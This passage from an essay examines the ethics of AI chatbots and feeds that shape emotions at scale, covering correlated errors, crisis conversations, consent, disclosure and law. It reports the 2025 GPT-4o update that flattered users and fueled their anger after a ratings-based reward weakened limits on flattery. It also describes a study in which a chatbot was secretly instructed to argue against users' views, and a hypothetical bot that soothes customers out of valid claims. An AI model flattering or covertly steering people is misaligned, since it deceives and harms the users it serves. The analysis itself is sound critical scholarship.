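A shift of 0.02 standard deviations is as large as the biggest effect in the Facebook experiment of 2012, but that experiment counted words in posts. If only the words changed, the shift pushed nobody into serious distress. The estimate of 200,000 people could also be too low, because one person's posts in a week contain so few words that their emotional content varies a lot by chance, which makes any real change in mood look smaller in standard deviations. The 200,000 is therefore an illustration, and nobody has measured how many people a feed pushes into serious distress.

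The calculation also assumes that everyone's distress changes by the same amount. Suppose a system raises the distress of a random 1% of people by two standard deviations and affects no one else. Average distress still rises by 0.02 standard deviations, but now about 590,000 people cross the threshold. If the system calms that 1% by the same amount, only about 50,000 drop back below the threshold, because few of them were above it already.

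Outsiders would struggle to detect an effect this small. A simple experiment needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. Most university researchers can't arrange an experiment of that size, although a large platform easily can.

### When one mistake reaches everyone

Suppose a million counselors have 100 clients each, and every counselor has an independent 1% chance, in any given week, of telling clients only what they want to hear. About 10,000 counselors will do so each week, giving bad advice to about a million people, and chance will seldom move that total by more than 20,000. If a single system with the same 1% risk advises all 100 million people, it usually gives none of them this bad advice, but about once in a hundred weeks it gives it to everyone. The long-run average is the same, but the system's errors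 are correlated, meaning that they tend to happen together.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's users a new version of its GPT-4o model. Besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. By April 27, staff could see the problem and changed the model's instructions. On April 28 they began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

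Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted this. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) that the behavior clearly went against the company's own guidelines. But the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well on the prepared tests, though none of those required for launch tracked sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI launched it even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

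The speed of the repair is also the best reply to the worry about correlated error. OpenAI replaced the model for everyone in less than a week. Nobody could find 10,000 flattering counselors in that time, let alone replace them. Philosophers and computer scientists call this issue algorithmic monoculture, in which everyone who makes a given type of decision uses the same algorithm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that it is less of a problem than its critics suppose. For instance, they doubt that it makes the same person more likely to be rejected everywhere.

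This reply works for conspicuous mistakes, such as flattery that fuels anger, because they produce odd conversations that people notice and share. But if an update made customers a little too ready to accept a wrong decision, their ratings would probably rise, and the people it misled would be the least likely to complain.

Competition might not help much either. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgments would. Ten insurers could each buy the complaints bot with the best record, and all ten would then misjudge the same kinds of claim. Buying different bots would only partly fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found in three datasets that more accurate models make similar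 mistakes.

People whom a model regularly misreads lose the most. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) points out that people in crisis may hint at their distress, or disguise it because of stigma, and that general-purpose chatbots aren't trained to interpret this. If one counselor misses a person's hints, she can try another who may understand them, but a model that misses them once will probably miss them again. Because the model's errors keep falling on her, she has a complaint that the counselors' clients don't have.

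### One policy for people in crisis

OpenAI's estimates show how many people depend on a single set of responses. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the share of weekly users whose conversations contained certain signs of trouble. The company had about 800 million weekly users then. By December 2026 it had more than 1.2 billion, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. The last column of the table is an extrapolation that applies the 2025 rates to the 2026 total.

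| Possible sign | Share of weekly users, October 2025 | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

The rates may well have changed, but OpenAI gave no new ones when it wrote about the subject in February and May 2026. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026), a study of people who seek support from chatbots during such troubles, still relies on the 0.15% figure.

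Even the 2025 rates are uncertain, because software has trouble counting rare events. Suppose one user in a thousand shows signs of suicidal planning. A detector that catches 90% of them, and wrongly flags one in a thousand of everyone else, will report a rate of 0.19% instead of 0.1%, and more than half of the people it flags will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty and adds that some people appear in more than one category. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people in a group of hundreds of millions will be suicidal whatever software they use.

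A change in the policy reaches all of these people at once. OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If that is right, one round of training did more good than any single clinic could. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, after another policy change in May 2026, ChatGPT's default model now gives better replies when signs of danger emerge over several conversations.

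Experts don't fully agree on what a good reply is. When clinicians rated the same replies for OpenAI, they agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. Among a million counselors, some would act on each side of such disagreements, and over the years their clients' experiences might show which side was right. Under a single AI policy, everyone gets replies based on the same side, so there is no other group to compare them with.

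Safeguards can also fail for everyone in the same position. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations on their teenagers' accounts. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alerts arrived. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputes the findings. If the testers are right, many parents may have the same gap in their protection and take the lack of alerts as a sign that their children are safe.

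### Feeling alike

A system that influences everyone might also make their emotions more alike. This happens only if it narrows the range of what people feel, for instance if a ranker hides both the most upsetting and the most thrilling posts. If everyone becomes calmer by the same amount, their emotions still differ as much as before.

Experiments that report only averages would miss a change in how widely people's anger varies. Suppose a ranker leaves average anger the same but shrinks everyone's distance from the average by 5%. If 5% of people were above some threshold of anger before, about 4.2% would be above it afterwards. That is roughly 800,000 fewer people per 100 million, four times the effect of the 0.02 shift. Researchers could check for this by comparing the spread of answers in each group.

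Emotional variety is useful to a community. The one nurse on a ward who worries more than her colleagues may be the first to notice that a new machine gives wrong doses. People also have different reasons for their feelings. A rent freeze may give a tenant good reason to be delighted and an indebted landlord good reason to worry. A system that moved both toward the same mild interest would make them less responsive to their own situations.

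Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, describe a slower process they call affective self-alienation. Over months of use, a person's emotional responses come to reflect the system's influence more than her own history and values. Because emotions direct attention, she may no longer notice what she has stopped caring about. Normally her friends could tell her that she had changed, but they may not see it either if the same system has changed them in the same direction. This would be a real difference from having her own counselor, who would not be influencing her friends as well.

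However, all of this is inference. Ifländer and colleagues offer a taxonomy and an argument, but they don't measure whether people's emotions are growing alike. There is also good reason to expect the opposite, since a chatbot adapts to each user and may encourage one person's anger on the same evening as it soothes another's. But that depends on how much the chatbot adapts. After withdrawing the flattering model, OpenAI admitted that a single default can't suit the preferences of 500 million people in every culture.

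### Allies who never get angry

Suppose a hundred tenants share a bad landlord. One will complain publicly whatever the others do. Another will join if one person already has, another if two have, and so on up to the most timid, who needs to see 99 others complain. Left alone, all hundred end up complaining. But suppose a calmer feed makes the tenant who needed two others slightly less angry, so that she now needs three. The protest then stops at two people, because everyone else needs to see at least three. The sociologist Mark Granovetter made examples of this kind famous in the 1970s.

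The tenant whom the feed calmed has lost very little, but the other tenants have lost an ally and, with her, a whole protest, even if the feed never affected their own feelings. They have also lost information, because each of them sees two complaints and concludes that most of the building is satisfied.

Nobody is entitled to another person's anger, so a tenant who takes up meditation and stops caring about the rent doesn't wrong her neighbors. But she made that choice herself. A landlord who tears down notices about a tenants' meeting wrongs the organizers, even though no tenant had a duty to attend, because he stops them from reaching people who might have come. A ranker that hides neighbors' posts from a tenant is more like the landlord than like the meditation, whatever the platform intended.

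A harder objection is that mobs form in the same way as protests. If the target were an innocent man falsely rumored to have committed a crime, rather than the landlord, everyone should be glad that the chain broke at two. So the tenants have a grievance over the loss of shared anger only when their anger is at least roughly justified, and a ranker that measures tone can't distinguish their case from the innocent man's.

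The counselors could calm the crucial tenant too, but only here and there, at different times and about different things. A ranker that lowers angry posts everywhere weakens every such chain at once. No one knows how often this prevents a petition or complaint. The feed experiments couldn't detect it because they changed what scattered individuals saw. Researchers would have to alter the feeds of whole towns or workplaces and count the petitions and complaints.

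### People who never used the system

People who close their accounts can still be affected by everyone else's. Coviello and colleagues found that gloomy posts in a rainy city spread to friends in dry ones, and the effects of a company's change to one person's feed could presumably spread the same way. Ifländer and colleagues use the term "third-party harms" for damage to the people around a user. Their clearest evidence is Cheng and colleagues' finding that people were less willing to make amends after a flattering chat than after a critical one.

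Suppose a man argues with his sister and then describes the argument to a flattering chatbot. She isn't part of that conversation and can't correct his account. He at least enjoys the flattery, but she doesn't get an apology. However, Cheng and colleagues measured what users intended to do rather than what they did, so the harm to people like his sister is an inference, though not a large one.

Friends and relatives may gain as well. A wife may have a calmer evening if her husband has talked through a bad day with a chatbot. Companies also involve other people deliberately. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a trusted contact feature for ChatGPT, which lets an adult user name someone to be notified if the user seems to need support. The contact then has to decide how seriously to take a machine's judgment about her friend.

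A flattering friend can do the same damage to a sister, so a flattering chatbot doesn't need millions of users to harm third parties. Scale matters when so many people consult the same one that expectations change. If a generation gets used to instant agreement, an honest friend may begin to seem unkind, even to people who have never used a chatbot. Ifländer and colleagues predict a shift like this, but nobody has yet shown that it happens.

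### Power that a company never abuses

Republican political theorists, of whom Philip Pettit is the best known, think that one person can make another unfree without ever interfering with her. (The name comes from the Roman republic and has nothing to do with the American party.) Their standard example is a slave with a kind master. He never gives an order she dislikes, but he could, and she lives well only as long as he stays kind. They call this relationship domination. In outline, the argument against a company with a population-scale system runs:

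1. A person is unfree if someone else has the power to interfere in her life at will, with nothing that forces that power to track her interests.
2. A company that controls a feed or a chatbot can change the moods of very many people whenever it likes.
3. Nothing effective forces it to do this in their interests.
4. So its users are unfree to that extent, however well it treats them.

The GPT-4o update illustrates the second step better than any deliberate abuse could. OpenAI expected the change to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. People who confided in the model found it behaving differently. A few days later, OpenAI restored the old version for their benefit, but they had no more say in that than in the original update.

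People may disagree about how much power this is. A master can sell a slave's children, whereas the hostile feed on X made people only modestly angrier, probably not for long, and users can leave whenever they want. OpenAI also gave way within days, which suggests that something constrains it, if only the fear of losing customers. That fear doesn't always benefit users, though, because people return to a chatbot that flatters them. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure at the company by the time of the update.

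A counselor has far more power over a devoted client than a platform has over a typical user, so a million counselors may dominate people more as individuals. But they can't act together. No counselor can calm a whole country in the week before an election, or make 50 million people slightly less angry about one scandal. A company with a single ranker can at least try, and it wouldn't need a large effect on anyone. The argument is strongest for this kind of power, which is over the public more than over any one person. Leaving the platform therefore doesn't free anyone from it. Nobody has measured how well such an attempt would work, either.

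### Whether tiny harms add up

Someone might accept everything so far and still say that there is no serious complaint unless at least one user has one. An example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon supports this. An accident traps a man called Jones in a television station, where he is getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean interrupting a World Cup match that millions are watching. Most people think the station should rescue him however many viewers there are, so millions of small disappointments apparently don't add up to outweigh his pain.

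Companies should be careful about adding up small effects across millions of people, because tiny benefits also add up to a large total. If a ranking system spares 100 million people a minute of irritation by burying a family's post about a hospital that turned their father away, the family still has a complaint, however large the total benefit. A platform that adds up the benefits has to add up the harms in the same way.

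A different example supports adding up small wrongs. A thief who takes one cent from each of 100 million bank accounts has stolen a million dollars, which is obviously serious, even though each victim has only a trivial complaint. But these small wrongs add up only because taking each cent was already theft. If he had found the coins on the street, picking up 100 million of them wouldn't have made him a criminal. Likewise, if a slight, hidden calming of one person wrongs her slightly, calming 100 million people may be a grave wrong. But if the calming is too slight to violate any right of hers, as Douglas's view allows, the number of people calmed can't by itself make it a grave wrong.

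The 200,000 people who cross the distress threshold have each moved by only 0.02 standard deviations. They feel almost exactly as they did before, and crossing a line that doctors drew partly for convenience doesn't make them much worse off. But if something happens at the threshold, such as a suicide attempt, a tiny push does a few people enormous harm.

About 5.2 million people would now be past the threshold, 5 million of whom would have been there anyway. None of the other 200,000 could prove that the system had made the difference, because anyone past the threshold could say only that there was about a 4% chance it had. But the system would still have harmed people, just as a factory whose fumes cause 4% of a city's lung cancers has harmed people even if no doctor can tell which patients they are.

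## Consent, disclosure and the law

People who live near a polluting factory never agreed to breathe its fumes. If they had, they would have less to complain about, and the same is true of people whose emotions an AI system changes. A company whose users had really agreed to a calmer feed could answer much of the case against it, including the charge of paternalism. Facebook's researchers claimed to have consent for their 2012 experiment, but they convinced few of their critics.

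### What Facebook's users had agreed to

Kramer and colleagues dealt with consent in one sentence of their article. They reasoned that the experiment was consistent with Facebook's Data Use Policy because only software had read people's posts, and that users had given informed consent by accepting the policy, which everyone does before opening an account. This argument about privacy addresses the complaint that researchers read users' posts, but not that Facebook changed what users saw.

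Facebook added the word "research" to the policy only four months after the experiment. Meyer (2018), in *The Cambridge Handbook of Consumer Privacy*, replies that the earlier version already let the company use data to keep its products "safe and secure". She thinks this covers checking whether the News Feed upsets people. She also thinks the wording hardly matters morally, because virtually nobody reads such policies. But accepting a policy without reading it can't amount to informed consent.

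American universities have review boards that check research on people before it starts. Most follow federal rules called the Common Rule, which normally require informed consent. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (Puschmann and Bozdag, 2014) reports the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's view that this means at least describing the research, disclosing foreseeable risks, giving people someone to contact and letting them opt out without penalty. Grimmelmann thinks Facebook didn't effectively do this. As a private company, however, Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

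Two of the three researchers, Jeffrey Hancock and Jamie Guillory, were at Cornell University at the time of the experiment. Cornell's review board decided that it did not need to review the experiment, because Facebook had run it independently and Hancock had seen only the results. The Laboratorium's *Parsing The Facebook Study's Authorship and Review* (2014) collects the accounts of what happened, which are hard to reconcile. The journal article credits all three researchers with designing the study, whereas Cornell described the academics' part before the analysis as "initial discussions". Susan Fiske, who edited the article, had understood from the researchers that Cornell's board had approved the study, when the board had only decided that no review was needed.

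In July 2014 the journal published an expression of concern. In it, Verma defended the decision to print the article but worried that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining consent and letting people opt out.

In *Facebook fights back with official response to 'emotional' study*, Kramer (2014) gave two reasons for the experiment and admitted that the article had not stated them clearly. The researchers wanted to test the common worry that friends' happy posts make people feel left out. They were also concerned that friends' gloomy posts might make people avoid Facebook, a commercial worry as well as a kind one. Kramer wrote that the goal was never to upset anyone. He apologized for the way the article described the research and for any anxiety it had caused, but not for going ahead without asking people. He also conceded that the benefits may not have justified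 the anxiety.

### Whether a test is worse than the change it tests

Facebook's defenders point out that companies constantly change their products without asking anyone. According to Meyer, Google was running more than 10,000 experiments a year by 2016, and a Bing user was taking part in about 15 experiments on any given day.

Meyer imagines a chief executive who suspects that employees would save more for retirement if they got a letter showing what colleagues their age were saving. She could send the letter to everyone, and nobody would expect her to get consent. If she sends it to a random half to find out whether it works, people may accuse her of experimenting on her staff. People have more qualms about a controlled test than about imposing the same untested practice on everybody, which Meyer calls the A/B illusion.

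On this view, Facebook's ranking had always decided which posts people missed, and the experiment was meant to find out how that affected them. It also wasn't obvious beforehand which users would be worse off.

Psychologists disagree about how common the A/B illusion is. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer says that people "freaked out" about random assignment even when it showed them essentially what they would have seen anyway. Esade's *Why do people hate corporate experiments?* describes research by Uri Simonsohn and colleagues, who found that hidden experiments sometimes make people furious and sometimes don't bother them at all, and that these reactions are predictable. They concluded that people dislike an experiment no more than the worst thing it does to anyone. If so, the public was angry because Facebook might have made some people sad, rather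 than because it had chosen them at random.

Puschmann and Bozdag found that defenders of Facebook's study weighed its drawbacks against its benefits, while critics asked who had made Facebook the scientist and its users the subjects. Pointing out that companies experiment all the time doesn't answer that question. Some tests also do things that no company would adopt as a policy. For example, the dating site OkCupid told some pairs of users that they were a 90% match when its own formula gave 20%. The site could hardly have done this to everyone, so comparing the test to an ordinary product change doesn't excuse it.

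If, as Meyer argues, a test is no worse than the change it tests, then a change that needs consent still needs it when the company skips the test. Research rules normally require a university team to get consent before trying a calming feed on a thousand people, but a platform can introduce the same feed to 100 million people without asking anyone.

Stricter rules for research alone would make the contrast worse. Meyer warns that companies would run the same experiments as internal quality control and stop publishing the results. Grimmelmann took the opposite side, objecting in an essay announced on The Laboratorium (2015) that Facebook and OkCupid had obtained neither informed consent nor a review board's approval. He also argued that such experiments broke a Maryland law that extends the Common Rule to private companies. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On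 Users Without Review Board* called this a stretched interpretation that would put companies at risk of breaking the law whenever they made basic changes to a product.

### Agreeing without knowing the direction

The experiment on X shows that researchers can alter feeds with consent. Piccardi and colleagues had approval from their university's review board, and participants consented before installing the browser extension. They received $20 for finishing and could withdraw at any time without penalty. But the researchers told them only the essentials about the study's purpose, because knowing more might have changed their answers. Participants therefore agreed without knowing whether their feeds would show them more hostility or less.

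This can still be real consent. Meyer defends broad consent, in which people agree to a kind of study without learning the details of each one. People often make considered decisions knowing that they don't have all the facts. Someone who lets a friend choose the film accepts that it may be sad, but not that the friend may drive her to another city instead. Broad consent therefore needs an honest description of the kind of thing that might happen.

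The participants' consent is a better defense of the experiment than the claim that it introduced no extra risks. Piccardi and colleagues also argue the latter, because platforms already rerank feeds and every hostile post they inserted was already on X. But the people who received extra hostile posts, about 11 a day on average, became angrier.

A platform can't use that defense for a permanent calming feed. Its users haven't volunteered, and they won't get their old feeds back. The platform also has no scientific reason to keep quiet about the direction, because it isn't trying to measure an effect that users' knowledge would spoil.

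A platform also cannot treat users' failure to notice as agreement. Meyer describes a casino company that tested whether gamblers could tell the difference between slot machines that kept 5% of their money and ones that kept 7%. They played both kinds equally often, and their larger losses on the 7% machines raised the company's gross profit by 40%, though none of them had agreed to lose more.

### What each kind of consent would permit

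Different forms of consent permit different things. An opt-in system does nothing until the user agrees, while an opt-out system runs until she refuses. Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to if asked. A user-set control lets each person decide how much the system influences her and change that decision later.

| Form of consent | Feed that ranks angry posts lower | Chatbot that distressed people seek out | Complaints bot |
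|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | On paper, any ranking the company likes | On paper, any style of reply | On paper, soothing every customer |
| Specific opt-in | Calming for those who choose it | The kind of help the user asks for | Soothing while someone checks the claim |
| Opt-out | Calming for everyone who leaves the setting alone | Reinterpretation until the user declines it | Soothing until the customer asks for plain answers |
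| Hypothetical consent | Probably fewer threats and insults, but not less anger in general | Short emergency measures | Nothing that makes a valid claim less likely to succeed |
| User-set control | As much calming as each user wants, on subjects she picks | Listening, advice or a new perspective, as she prefers | A choice of tone, with no effect on the claim |

Terms of service give a platform the broadest permission to influence its users' emotions but the weakest justification for doing so. Pi, Turkay and Bogiatzis-Gibbons (2025) note in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* that people faced with dense legal text often agree in a hurry without fully understanding it. Meyer suggests putting the important terms in a separate document with a short quiz that users have to pass. This would make consent better informed, but not more voluntary where one platform is the only place to find a school's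 announcements or a tenants' group, since people there can't realistically refuse.

Opt-out has the opposite weakness, because people are free to refuse but may not know there is anything to refuse. If 4% of users turn off a calming feed, many of the other 96% will never have found the setting. In 2016 the note-taking company Evernote announced that some employees would be able to read users' notes to check its software, unless users opted out. After protests, it promised that employees would read only the notes of people who opted in.

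Hypothetical consent is useful when there is no time to ask, as when a man tells a chatbot that he is about to kill himself. For everyday calming, it is mostly guesswork. Puschmann and Bozdag quote the commentator Mary DeRosa, who thought that some people would knowingly have agreed to research like the Facebook study, but that probably none of them had.

Surveys can improve the guess, though the best available one only partly fits. *On manipulation by emotional AI* reports a representative survey of 2,068 British adults about technologies that read and respond to emotions. Only 19% were comfortable with faked videos and automated accounts that spread emotional messages for political or social causes, and 59% were uncomfortable. These cases differ from a calming feed because people were judging deception as well as emotional influence.

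The survey's other relevant question, which is closer to this case, described a toy that listens to a child's tone of voice and might try to cheer up a sad child. Opinion divided almost evenly, with 38% comfortable, 34% uncomfortable and 28% unsure. But 63% had concerns about what the toy would say or advise, and 68% about who could get the data. The statements mentioned these concerns, which may have encouraged people to agree. One participant in an earlier discussion group feared that the AI would correct a child "in a path that is right for the AI". Since opinion is this divided about a toy meant to help children, a company can't assume that people would consent to a feed meant to help them.

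User-set controls respect these differences best. A woman who sets her feed to show fewer angry posts after ten at night is using the platform to regulate her own emotions. The control has to work as labeled, and it should be easy to reverse and allow exceptions, such as posts about her own building. People often want things in the moment that they wish they didn't want, such as another hour of furious argument, and a setting lets them decide while they are calm. But their calm judgment isn't always better. Someone who switched off political anger in a quiet year may want it back when her city closes the local hospital, so the platform should remind her now and then that the setting is on.

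Consent does least to justify the complaints bot. The insurer's customer might gladly accept a gentle tone while she waits. But she can't give informed consent to being soothed out of a valid claim, even by ticking a box before the chat begins, because she would hardly agree to drop the claim if she understood that it was valid.

### People whom nobody asked

Suppose every reader on a platform has freely chosen a calmer feed. A family posting about a hospital that turned their father away still loses most of its audience, even though no one in the family agreed to that.

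The family's complaint is weaker than it would be if the platform had hidden the post without its readers' consent. That consent affects even people who didn't give it, because it turns the platform's decision to hide a post into many readers' decisions not to look.

A user's consent doesn't cover everyone a calming system affects. The tenants whose protest never starts, the sister who doesn't get an apology and the patients of a doctor who has stopped worrying may all be worse off because of someone else's choice. They can't be asked beforehand because nobody knows who they will be. If a calming system needed consent from everyone it might indirectly affect, no one could ever switch one on, but under the same rule no one could publish an ordinary newspaper.

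A community needs some way to decide together about effects like these. Puschmann and Bozdag list conditions that the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposes for experiments that introduce a technology into society. These include informed consent, approval by democratically legitimate bodies, protection for vulnerable people, some influence for the subjects over how the experiment runs, and starting small and scaling up carefully. A platform could meet several of these conditions by trying a calming ranker in a few towns whose councils had agreed, and publishing what happened to complaints and petitions there. The people affected would then have somebody to hold to account, although they wouldn't each have a veto.

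### Whether telling people is enough

Disclosure requires less of a company than consent does. A platform could announce that it ranks angry posts lower and leave people to decide whether to stay. Some philosophers whom Puschmann and Bozdag cite consider persuasion manipulative unless people undergo it voluntarily and the persuader reveals her intentions beforehand. An announcement meets only the second condition.

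Disclosure also has to be specific to be of much use. A general statement about ranking wouldn't help the tenant much, but a line in her feed saying "14 angry posts about your building are lower down" would. She could open those posts, which would almost restore her choice.

Disclosure remedies only the wrong of hiding something. A companion chatbot that begs its user to stay is hiding nothing, so disclosure does not address the pressure it applies. If an insurer told customers that its bot was meant to make them feel better about refusals, more of those with valid claims might persist, but those who gave up would still lose money they were owed.

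Companies may fear that disclosing an influence will stop it from working. The AI label effect suggests that comfort does work slightly less well when people know it comes from software. A feed is different, because a post that someone never reaches can't anger her even if she knows the platform moved it down. Disclosure does take away her impression that her neighbors are calm, but she is better off without it if it is false.

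The best recent comparison of hidden and obvious influence concerns opinions. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot for all eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

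The hidden campaign moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, even though people could tell that the open chatbot was trying to persuade them. If the policy had been on a ballot, those shifts would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The two groups received very different doses, so the comparison doesn't show that openness makes influence stronger. The secretly instructed chatbot raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it. When it came up, the relevant sentences ran to about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even for people who had received the hidden arguments, Velez and colleagues estimated an effect of only 0.068. But they measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, and the hidden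 arguments' effect when many of those arguments were weeks old. Everyone had also agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive content, so nobody was wholly unprepared.

The result is less encouraging about covert calming than about covert political persuasion. The hidden campaign was weak partly because people rarely talk to chatbots about economic policy. But a chatbot can use a soothing tone in every reply, whatever the subject, and a feed can leave out angry posts every time someone opens it. Nobody has run an eight-week experiment of this kind on emotions, so the effect of covert calming could be larger or smaller than that of the political campaign.

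Secrecy also had a downside for the provider. Participants in the hidden group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Their actual use didn't fall measurably. Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch such a campaign by sending a chatbot the same prompts over time and looking for changes in its answers. The same method would catch changes in a chatbot's tone. It would be much harder to use on feeds, because each user sees a different one.

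### What European law forbids

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the best-known law on manipulation by AI. Its ban on manipulative systems has applied since February 2025. To break it, a system has to meet all of these conditions:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- Their aim or effect is to distort people's behavior materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
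- People therefore make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Good intentions are no excuse under these conditions, because a harmful effect is enough. *On manipulation by emotional AI* traces how this rule was negotiated. The European Commission's 2021 draft covered systems "intended to distort human behavior", and in 2023 the European Parliament proposed including those that merely have that effect.

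Well-meant influence usually escapes the ban for another reason: it does no significant harm. In its guidelines of February 2025, the Commission considers such harm unlikely from a music service that detects its listeners' moods and avoids playing them too many depressing songs, or from a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. People who quit may suffer for a few weeks, but the Commission thinks the benefit to their health outweighs this.

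The law therefore protects people from harm but permits most wrongs that cause none. A calming feed that left its users no worse off would be legal even if they didn't know about it and would have objected. The complaints bot carries more legal risk, since harm under the act's preamble includes damage to financial interests. If an insurer trained its bot to talk customers out of valid claims, a regulator could argue that the bot deceives them into a costly decision. The insurer would reply that politeness isn't a manipulative technique, and the outcome might depend on how its internal documents described the bot's purpose.

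The preamble also says that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment, that follows medical standards such as getting the patient's explicit consent. A supervised therapy chatbot could rely on this exemption. A general-purpose assistant that comforts people at night probably couldn't, but it would need the exemption only if it harmed someone.

The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition software in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The act's definition includes only systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so it doesn't cover a bot that detects anger in a typed complaint. The ban also gives call center staff more protection than the customers they are paid to calm. The employer may not use software to infer its staff's emotions from their voices, but the Commission's guidelines allow it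 to analyze customers' voices for anger.

Another European law, the Digital Services Act of 2022, covers feeds and forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people. The largest platforms must also assess the risks that their ranking systems pose to mental health and public debate, and offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. That option gives users some control, but it wouldn't guarantee them a feed that isn't ranked to calm them, because a ranker can lower every angry post for everyone without using any data about them.

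### American states and the developers' own rules

American states have mostly regulated AI therapy and companionship. Illinois went furthest with an August 2025 law that allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy. They may use AI for administrative work, but may not let it communicate therapeutically with clients or detect their emotions. Nevada also passed a law in 2025, which prohibits companies from claiming that their AI can provide mental health care.

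The Illinois law would keep Therabot from treating people there on its own, even if the treatment works. It puts far fewer limits on the general-purpose chatbots that people already use for comfort, as long as nobody markets them as therapy. Such a ban may steer people from products that clinicians have tested to ones they haven't, though it also protects people from companies that sell untested software as treatment.

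New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and both require some disclosure that the companion isn't human. New York requires this disclosure to be repeated at least every three hours during long conversations. California requires similar reminders, along with a suggestion to take a break, for users the company knows are minors. Neither law would have much effect on a companion that pleads with an adult to stay, as long as it discloses that it is software. Both also exclude bots that only provide customer service, so they don't cover the complaints bot.

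Developers' published guidelines are stricter about manipulation than any of these laws, but they are promises, not legal duties. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, bars them from using psychological manipulation, concealment of relevant facts or selective emphasis to steer users toward an agenda of their own. The complaints bot serves the insurer's agenda rather than its own, so a broader commitment in the 2025 version matters more here. In that version, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

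The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 permits appeals to emotion only when they are accurate and relevant, which resembles Noggle's view that emotions should suit the situation. It also bars businesses that build products on Claude from using Claude to manipulate customers against their own interests. It suggests that Claude is probably manipulating someone if it would not be comfortable telling her how it is influencing her, or if it expects her to be upset on finding out.

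The test works well for the complaints bot, because no insurer would want to tell the customer that it rewards the bot when people with valid claims give up. It works less well for the calming feed, because some users would be upset to learn about the feed and others grateful, and the platform can't tell which users are which without asking them.

Guidelines like these also depend on the company noticing when a model breaks them, which OpenAI failed to do before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.
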